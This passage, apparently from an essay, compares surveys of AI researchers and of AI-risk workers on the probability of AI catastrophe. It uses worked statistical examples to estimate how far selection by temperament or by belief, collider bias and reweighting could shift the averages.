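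### What the 3% means

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed an even larger group in the summer of 2024 and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors of recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

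The 3.4% is the share of people who named existential risk as their main worry, not a probability, so it can't be compared with AI Impacts' median of 5%. Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is certain to spread misinformation. If they all name misinformation as their main worry, the UCL question will give 0% for existential risk and the AI Impacts question will give a median of 5%. But someone who thinks the chance of extinction is only 1% may still name it as their main worry, because nothing else would be as bad.

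Researchers in the AI Impacts survey did combine these views. Of 11 possible problems, false information concerned the most respondents, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. At least half of respondents also put the risk of extinction or something similar at 5% or more.

The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team put another 4.0% under alignment and control, 2.0% under advanced AI, 1.6% under safety and 1.0% under disempowerment. With existential risk, these add up to 12%, though the true share is probably lower because one answer could go into as many as three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. But the article's conclusion, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far, because the survey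 shows only that few researchers worry about extinction most. It didn't ask how many worry about it at all.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from only 4.3% of the people they emailed. They did not pay respondents, and they assume that people interested in the survey's questions were more likely to answer. The survey also asked about corporate influence and training data, so it may have attracted critics of AI companies as easily as people afraid of extinction.

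### Did the questions or the funders tilt the results?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several objections to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. Some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, answered but later regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

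That assumption was part of the question about the long-run effects of such machines, where the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5%. It doesn't explain that median, because the three extinction questions had no such assumption and their medians were 5% or 10%.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, because this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how much they disagree. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. She argues that they're still worth having, because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false.

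A study of college graduates gives a stronger reason to distrust the numbers. Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the researchers first gave them examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that experts who have thought a lot about AI, and have presumably seen more such comparisons, don't give lower estimates than other experts. Selection by belief could also explain that. AI Impacts could test its reply by giving the lightning example to a random half of its next respondents.

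Some researchers also suspect that EA donors influenced the survey's framing, because Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it. Grace replies that she can easily find funding for this kind of work and so has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also goes to respondents, to recruit people who wouldn't otherwise take part. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction.

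This is a good reason to doubt that the organisers tilted the results on purpose. But funders also influence which surveys exist, and without donors who care about human extinction, perhaps nobody would have asked thousands of researchers how likely it is.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that junior researchers are more likely to respond. An earlier survey of authors at two machine learning conferences supports her suspicion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that those who responded had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much researchers publish and are cited) than those who didn't. This probably matters little for risk estimates, because Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely people thought extremely bad outcomes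 were.

### Asking people who work on AI risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, most of them at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind or three other organisations. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports that 44 people (38%) answered. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean was about 40%. The other question was how likely the same outcome was because of a lack of technical safety research. The median answer to that was 20% and the mean was about 30%.

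Some of these people gave answers around 2% and others above 95%. They were also less alarmed than Bensinger had expected. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would put the risk from too little safety research above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group (58%) did.

A few people from one organisation can noticeably change the average of such a small group. In the EA Forum discussion *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger reported that the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer averaged 80% on the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted. Without them, the overall mean would have been about 35% instead of 40%. Respondents from OpenAI averaged about 21%.

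A similar survey in August 2020 went to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 (56%) responded. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and their mean was 23%, even though the question also covered deliberate misuse. So two surveys of much the same community, nine months apart, had medians of 10% and 30%.

Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI, which explains some of the difference. The answer format may explain more. Bensinger let people enter any number, but people in the 2020 survey chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal.

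The newest estimates come from a February 2026 survey of attendees at a small summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. A commenter objected that the organisers had invited people who shared a particular set of views, given them memos by influential members of the same group, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but agreed that the event selected for such views.

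*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a 2026 panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Grace and colleagues recount that in the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may therefore still expect AI to do serious harm.

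### Worry can raise or lower the chance of answering

People who think AI might kill everyone have a good reason to spend 15 minutes answering a survey about it. The two surveys of people working on AI risk had response rates of 38% and 56%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts and about 10% for Field. Personal contact probably explains some of this difference, since colleagues passed on many of Bensinger's invitations. But people may also be more likely to reply when a survey is about the subject they work on. In Bensinger's survey, respondents who gave high risk estimates wrote many more comments, which suggests that worried people were willing to put in more effort.

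Worry can also keep people quiet. One participant in the 2020 survey recalled worrying that answering 65% to questions where respected effective altruists might say 10% would make the community look weird. This person answered honestly, but someone more anxious about other people's opinions might have skipped the survey or given a lower number. Bensinger suggested that some people with high estimates avoid stating them publicly because they fear starting a panic or being blamed for one. Others may avoid the subject because it frightens them.

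Some people decline surveys because they worry about what the research will lead to. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a quick way to explain why, and 12 did. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent effects they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or less attention to the harm AI already does. An anxious temperament could therefore make someone more or less likely to respond, depending on what they are anxious about.

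### How large is the gap?

People who have only chosen to attend an event about AI risk can be a very worried group, even if they don't work on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before the event, the Harvard audience's median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was between 40% and 60%, around ten times the AI researchers' median.

For people who work on AI risk, the closest comparisons are:

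| Question | People working on AI risk | AI researchers in general | Gap in medians | Gap in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that people can't control, or that doesn't do what they intended | 30%, mean 40% (2021) | 10%, mean 20.5% (2022) | 20 points | About 20 points |
| Catastrophe from AI at any time | 10%, mean 23% (2020) | 5%, mean 15.7% (2022) | 5 points | About 7 points |
| Extinction or disempowerment before 2100, or within 100 years | 25%, mean 34.1% (2026) | 5%, mean 14.4% (2023) | 20 points | About 20 points |

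In each comparison, the people working on AI risk answered a broader question, which probably makes the gap look larger than it is. The 2020 and 2021 surveys also counted futures in which humanity survives but falls far short of its potential. The 2026 question covered disasters of every kind, not just those caused by AI. It was also asked more than two years after the survey in the other column, and AI advanced a great deal in between.

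The gap can disappear when the experts are asked a narrower question. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, 15 experts on existential risk gave a median probability of 4.75% for extinction from AI by 2100. AI researchers in general gave about the same figure, 5%, but their question also counted disempowerment. If both groups had answered the same question, the experts' figure would probably have been higher, but perhaps not by 20 points.

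Knowledge and exposure may account for some of the gap. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them little. This four-point difference is nearly as large as the smallest gap in the table. Grace and colleagues point out that selection could also explain it, since people who already believed the risk was higher may have thought about the topic more. The first version of their paper also reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. That figure must be a mistake, because elsewhere the same paper gives this group a median of 5% on the same question.

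Selection by belief, exposure, knowledge and temperament could all contribute to a gap of 5 to 20 points. None of these surveys seems to have included a personality test that could separate temperament from the other three.

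## How far could selection by temperament shift a survey's average?

People who work on AI risk give median estimates 5 to 20 percentage points higher than AI researchers in general. Selection by temperament could plausibly explain about one point of that gap, or might even narrow it. Selection by belief could explain the whole gap. The reasoning starts from a formula that holds for any group drawn from a larger population.

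### The general formula

Let Y be a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Let S be 1 for people in the group, whether they joined a community or answered a survey, and 0 for everyone else. P(S) is the share of the population in the group.

The group's average estimate is E[YS] / P(S), where E means the average over the whole population, because multiplying by S removes everyone outside the group. The covariance of Y and S, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is E[YS] − E[Y]P(S). Dividing the covariance by P(S) therefore gives

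group average − population average = Cov(Y, S) / P(S).

For example, suppose eight people out of ten put the risk at 5% and two put it at 30%, for an average of 10%. If one person from each group answers a survey, the survey's average is 17.5%, which is 7.5 points too high. The covariance between answering the survey and the risk estimate is 35/10 − 10 × 0.2 = 1.5, and dividing that by the response rate of 0.2 gives the same 7.5 points.

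Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the same error as a product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between people's estimates and whether they are in the group. Meng calls this data quality, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. The middle term depends only on f, the share of the population in the group, and gets smaller as f grows. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of everyone's estimates. If everybody agreed, σ would be zero and it wouldn't matter who answered.

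In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, f was 0.15, and Grace and colleagues report a standard deviation of 23 points for the main extinction question. If the researchers who didn't reply disagree with one another about as much, the error is ρ × 2.38 × 23, or about 55ρ. A correlation of 0.05 between estimating a high risk and replying would raise the average by 2.7 points. By Meng's formula for effective sample size, the survey's 2,778 responses would then be about as accurate as a random sample of 71 people. But ρ would have to be about 0.15 for selective response to have doubled the average from 8.1% to the survey's 16.2%.

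Nobody can calculate ρ from the survey itself, because everyone in it replied. Researchers need an outside benchmark, which is only occasionally available. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys with official records of COVID-19 vaccinations. By May 2021, a Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, while a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2. Surveys of what people privately believe about AI can't be checked this way, because there are no official records of those beliefs.

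*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to that paper, objects that the formula leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias. For example, if someone believes the risk from AI is 30% but writes 10% to avoid looking odd, the survey's average will be wrong even if everybody answers.

### Selection on temperament alone

Now assume that neuroticism affects who joins and that, among equally neurotic people, joining has nothing to do with their estimates. Assume also that the link between neuroticism and estimates is a straight line with correlation r. People one standard deviation above average in neuroticism then give estimates r × σ higher than average. If members are d standard deviations above the population average, their estimates are higher by

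shift = d × r × σ.

The calculation works better in log-odds than in percentages. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so the resulting probability can't go below 0% or above 100%.

I use the AI researchers' median, 5%, as the population's typical estimate. I assume the other inputs, r = 0.15 and a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. Nobody has measured r for estimates of AI risk, but 0.15 is within the range of correlations between neuroticism and fear of AI in the general public.

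The assumed standard deviation of 2 can be checked against the AI researchers' actual answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which compares AI models' answers with the researchers', reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. If log-odds follow a bell curve around 5%, an upper limit of 70% implies a standard deviation of about 2.3. That figure also predicts the gap of about 19 points that the survey found between the 25th and 75th percentiles. So 2 is slightly low, but the difference hardly affects the results.

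If members are 0.3 standard deviations more neurotic than the population, the shift is 0.3 × 0.15 × 2 = 0.09, and 5% becomes 5.4%. If they are 0.39 standard deviations less neurotic, about the largest gap reported for men in the 2018 EA Survey, 5% becomes 4.5%. Using the survey's average of 16.2% and standard deviation of 23 points, the same differences would raise the average by about 1.0 percentage point or lower it by about 1.3.

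An increase from 5% to 20% is a shift of 1.56 in log-odds, so d × r would have to be 0.78. If r = 0.15, members would have to be 5.2 standard deviations more neurotic than the population. If d = 0.3, r would have to be 2.6, but a correlation can't exceed 1.

### Larger effects and extreme scores

Stronger assumptions don't change this much. Each cell below shows what a typical estimate of 5% would become:

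| | Members calmer, d = −0.39 | Members more neurotic, d = 0.3 | Members much more neurotic, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.15 | 4.5% | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| r = 0.30 | 4.0% | 5.9% | 7.8% |
| r = 0.50 | 3.4% | 6.6% | 10.5% |

Short questionnaires make both d and r look smaller than they are, but random error also makes the risk estimates look more spread out, which partly offsets this. If the neuroticism test and the risk estimates both had a reliability of 0.7, the true shift would be the measured shift divided by 0.7, and the 5.4% would become 5.6%.

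Several traits could also act together. If neuroticism, scrupulosity and a third trait were uncorrelated, and each had d = 0.3 and r = 0.15, their shifts would add up and raise 5% to 6.4%. It would take about 17 such traits to reach 20%.

Perhaps the link is nonlinear, and only very anxious people give higher estimates. Suppose people more than two standard deviations above average in neuroticism put the risk at 50%, and everyone else puts it at 5%. The first group makes up 2.3% of the population, so the population's average estimate is 6.0%. In a community whose average neuroticism is 0.3 standard deviations higher, with the same spread, that group makes up 4.5% and the average estimate is 7.0%. The gap is only one percentage point, even though the very anxious people's estimates are ten times as high as everyone else's.

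With a link like this, a community could have a higher average estimate without being more neurotic on average. If it attracted both very anxious and very calm people, and its neuroticism scores were 1.3 times as spread out as the population's, 6.2% of members would be above the cutoff and the average estimate would be 7.8%. But effective altruists' scores in 2018 were only about 1.08 times as spread out as those of the student comparison group. That difference would raise the average estimate by about 0.4 percentage points.

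Even if a community took only people from the most neurotic tenth of the population, d would be about 1.75, and with r = 0.15 the typical estimate would rise from 5% to 8.2%. If everyone came from the most neurotic hundredth, it would rise to 10.5%. None of the surveyed communities is close to this neurotic. The median LessWrong reader in 2012 scored at the 27th percentile for neuroticism.

### Selection by belief is much stronger

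People who think AI will probably kill everyone have an obvious reason to work on preventing it, whatever their temperament. The same formula applies to this selection, but r = 1 because the selected trait is the estimate itself. Members' estimates then need to average only 0.78 standard deviations above the population's for 5% to become 20%.

It doesn't take much selection to produce a difference of that size. If log-odds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, people need only become about 2.5 times as likely to join with each tenfold increase in their odds, such as from 1% to 9%. That seems modest for a choice of career. If neuroticism correlates with log-odds at r = 0.15, each standard deviation of neuroticism would have to make people about 180 times as likely to join to produce the same difference.

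Suppose 10,000 people know the arguments, half of them anxious and half calm. Of these, 8,000 put the risk at 2% and 2,000 put it at 40%, for an average of 9.6%. In the first case below, 25% of the anxious people and 15% of the calm people give the high estimate. In the second, 20% of each group do.

| | Selection by temperament | Selection by belief |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | 10% of anxious people, 1% of calm people | 10% of people who say 40%, 1% of people who say 2% |
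| Number of members | 550 | 280 |
| Share of members who are anxious | 91% | 50% |
| Members' average estimate | 11.2% | 29.1% |

In both cases, one group is ten times as likely to join as the other. Selection by temperament makes the community overwhelmingly anxious but raises its average estimate by less than two points, whereas selection by belief raises the average by almost 20 points without changing the mix of temperaments.

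The audience at the 2026 Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a real example of a large gap. The talk probably didn't attract many people who find the subject silly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 93% of the audience agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience's average estimate of the risk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for AI researchers.

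Selection needn't explain that whole gap. People answering the Harvard question were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, chose from ranges instead of filling in a blank, and answered more than two years after the researchers did. But temperament can't plausibly explain most of the gap. To raise a typical estimate from 5% to 50% with r = 0.15, the audience would have to be almost ten standard deviations more neurotic than the researchers.

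Selection by belief can also lower the average of the group used for comparison. The Harvard paper suggests that career choice may make AI researchers' estimates too low, since people who think a technology is extremely dangerous may not want to build it. A field's average also falls when worried people leave to work on safety, but in the example with 10,000 people it would fall only from 9.6% to 9.0%, because so few leave.

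In the EA Forum discussion *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a commenter compares surveys of safety researchers to surveys of philosophers of religion. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, which doesn't show that most philosophers do.

### Why correlations inside the community can mislead

Selection can also distort the relationship between two traits. Statisticians call this collider bias. It can arise when both traits affect whether someone is in a group and researchers study only that group.

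Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, illustrate selection bias with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but if you hear the bell and see that one coin is tails, you know the other is heads.

Joining a community can work like the bell. Take 400 people, half of them anxious and half of them exposed to the arguments, with no relationship between the two. One in five people joins if they are anxious, exposed or both, and nobody else joins:

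| | Exposed to the arguments | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 100 people, 20 join | 100 people, 20 join |
| Calm | 100 people, 20 join | 100 people, none join |

Half of the 40 exposed members are anxious, as are all 20 unexposed members. The correlation between anxiety and exposure is therefore −0.5 in the community, though it is zero in the population. A researcher who surveyed only members might conclude that studying the arguments makes people less anxious.

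As in the earlier example of scrupulous researchers, this could hide an effect of anxiety on estimates. Suppose exposed people put the risk at 20% and unexposed people at 5%, and anxiety adds three points to either figure. In the population, anxious people average 15.5% and calm people 12.5%. In the community, anxious members still average 15.5%, but all the calm members are exposed, so they average 20%. In a survey of members, anxious people would give lower estimates than calm people, even though anxiety raises estimates.

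The r in the shift formula therefore has to come from the wider population, not from members. We also can't rely too heavily on the weak links between neuroticism and cause priorities among effective altruists, since selection may have hidden a stronger one.

Selection has reversed the results of some studies. Only 5.5% of the 9.2 million people invited to join UK Biobank, a large British health study, took part. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) found that participants born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health. In the census, the older group was more likely to report it. Presumably many older people in poor health didn't volunteer. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* gives another suspected case, the "obesity paradox",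 in which obesity seems to protect people who are old or chronically ill.

Similarly, people at the Harvard talk who knew little about AI risk may have come mainly because they were already worried. Before the talk, those who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as those who didn't, whereas among AI researchers, those who have thought more about the subject give higher estimates. The analysis included only 89 people, though, so the survey could easily have missed a modest correlation between knowledge and estimates.

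The amount of bias depends on how the two causes combine. If anxiety doubled a person's chance of joining, exposure tripled it, and having both multiplied it by six, two-thirds of members would be anxious in both the exposed and unexposed groups. Selection would then create no false correlation between anxiety and exposure among members.

The bias can also be tiny when selection is weak. Munafò and colleagues simulated a study of about 500,000 people drawn from nine million, in which a trait and an outcome each had a moderate effect on taking part. A genetic score that correlated at 0.3 with the trait then had a false association of only −0.003 with the outcome. The simulated study was large enough to detect this often, but a survey of 1,500 effective altruists wouldn't be. Selection into AI safety is probably much stronger, at least for exposure to the ideas, because hardly anyone works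 on preventing a danger they have never read about.

### Reweighting

If a community has a larger share of anxious people than the population does, a survey can correct for this by counting each anxious person's answer less. In the example of selection by temperament, anxious members average 11.5% and calm members 7.7%. Giving each group half the total weight, as in the population, brings the community's average back to exactly 9.6%.

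In the example of selection by belief, reweighting members by temperament doesn't change the average. Anxious and calm members both average 29.1%, so any mixture of them does too. The calm members are unusual among calm people, because most of them joined after concluding that the risk was high.

Reweighting also requires knowing how neurotic the population is, and the surveys differ on that. A researcher using the norms from the 2018 EA Survey would count neurotic men more heavily, while one using AE Studio's Brazilian norms would count neurotic people less heavily. If neurotic members give higher estimates, the first correction would raise the average and the second would lower it.

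The timing of the personality test also matters. Suppose 20 of 100 members are anxious when they join, the same share as in the population. Half of the anxious members and half of the calm ones put the risk at 10%, and the rest put it at 30%, so the average is 20%. Twenty calm members who put it at 30% then become anxious because of that belief. If members take the test after this, the anxious ones average 25% and the calm ones 16.7%. Reweighting to match the population would lower the average to 18.3%, even though selection by temperament had not biased the original 20%.

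Weighting can reduce the bias caused by who chooses to answer a survey, but it doesn't always remove it. Van Alten and colleagues weighted UK Biobank volunteers to match a census with a 95% response rate, using age, education, health and several other characteristics. The weights removed 87% of the bias on average in one set of comparisons, but the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured characteristics, such as personality, may also affect who volunteers. The US Census Bureau's vaccine survey was weighted by race and education and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points.

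Weighting also makes a sample less informative, because it relies heavily on a few people from underrepresented groups. It reduced UK Biobank's effective sample size to 32% of the original. A similar loss would reduce the effective size of AE Studio's sample of 125 alignment researchers to about 40. Correcting only for neuroticism would reduce the effective size by about 9% for a difference of 0.3. But weighting can't make up for people who never join. The table of 400 people has no calm, unexposed members to count more heavily.

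### Measuring people before they join and after they leave

The main problem with testing people before they encounter the arguments, as suggested earlier, is that few of them will join. If one student in 200 later joined an AI safety or EA group, researchers would have to test 20,000 students to get 100 future members, about the number needed to detect a difference of 0.4.

An early test is less useful for measuring selection by belief. Students who have never thought about AI risk can give a number, but it may be a poor predictor of what they will think after reading one essay. Asking them about human extinction might also make some of them curious enough to read that essay. Asking again afterward would help researchers distinguish people the arguments persuaded from people who were already worried.

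Some people are also more likely than others to drop out of long studies. Munafò and colleagues describe a British study that began with 14,541 pregnancies, about 75% of those eligible. Mothers who smoked more heavily or had a higher body mass index were less likely to keep taking part. If anxious students ignored later questionnaires about AI, a study that began with a representative sample would gradually lose the participants whose answers mattered most.

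Following people who leave the community would show whether anxious or skeptical members leave sooner, but researchers would have to reach nearly all of them. If they find 80 of 100 current and former members, and those members' estimates average 20%, the true average for all 100 could be anywhere from 16% to 36%, depending on the missing 20. Former members can also change their minds after leaving, so researchers would need their estimates from before they left. This method would still miss people who applied and were rejected, or who read one essay and lost interest.

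A small random sample would reduce the bias from who chooses to answer more than another open survey link would. An organisation with a list of fellowship alumni could choose 200 of them at random, pay them to take part, and keep contacting them until nearly all had replied. That would give a good estimate of what the alumni think, but it wouldn't show what they would have thought if they had never become interested in AI risk.
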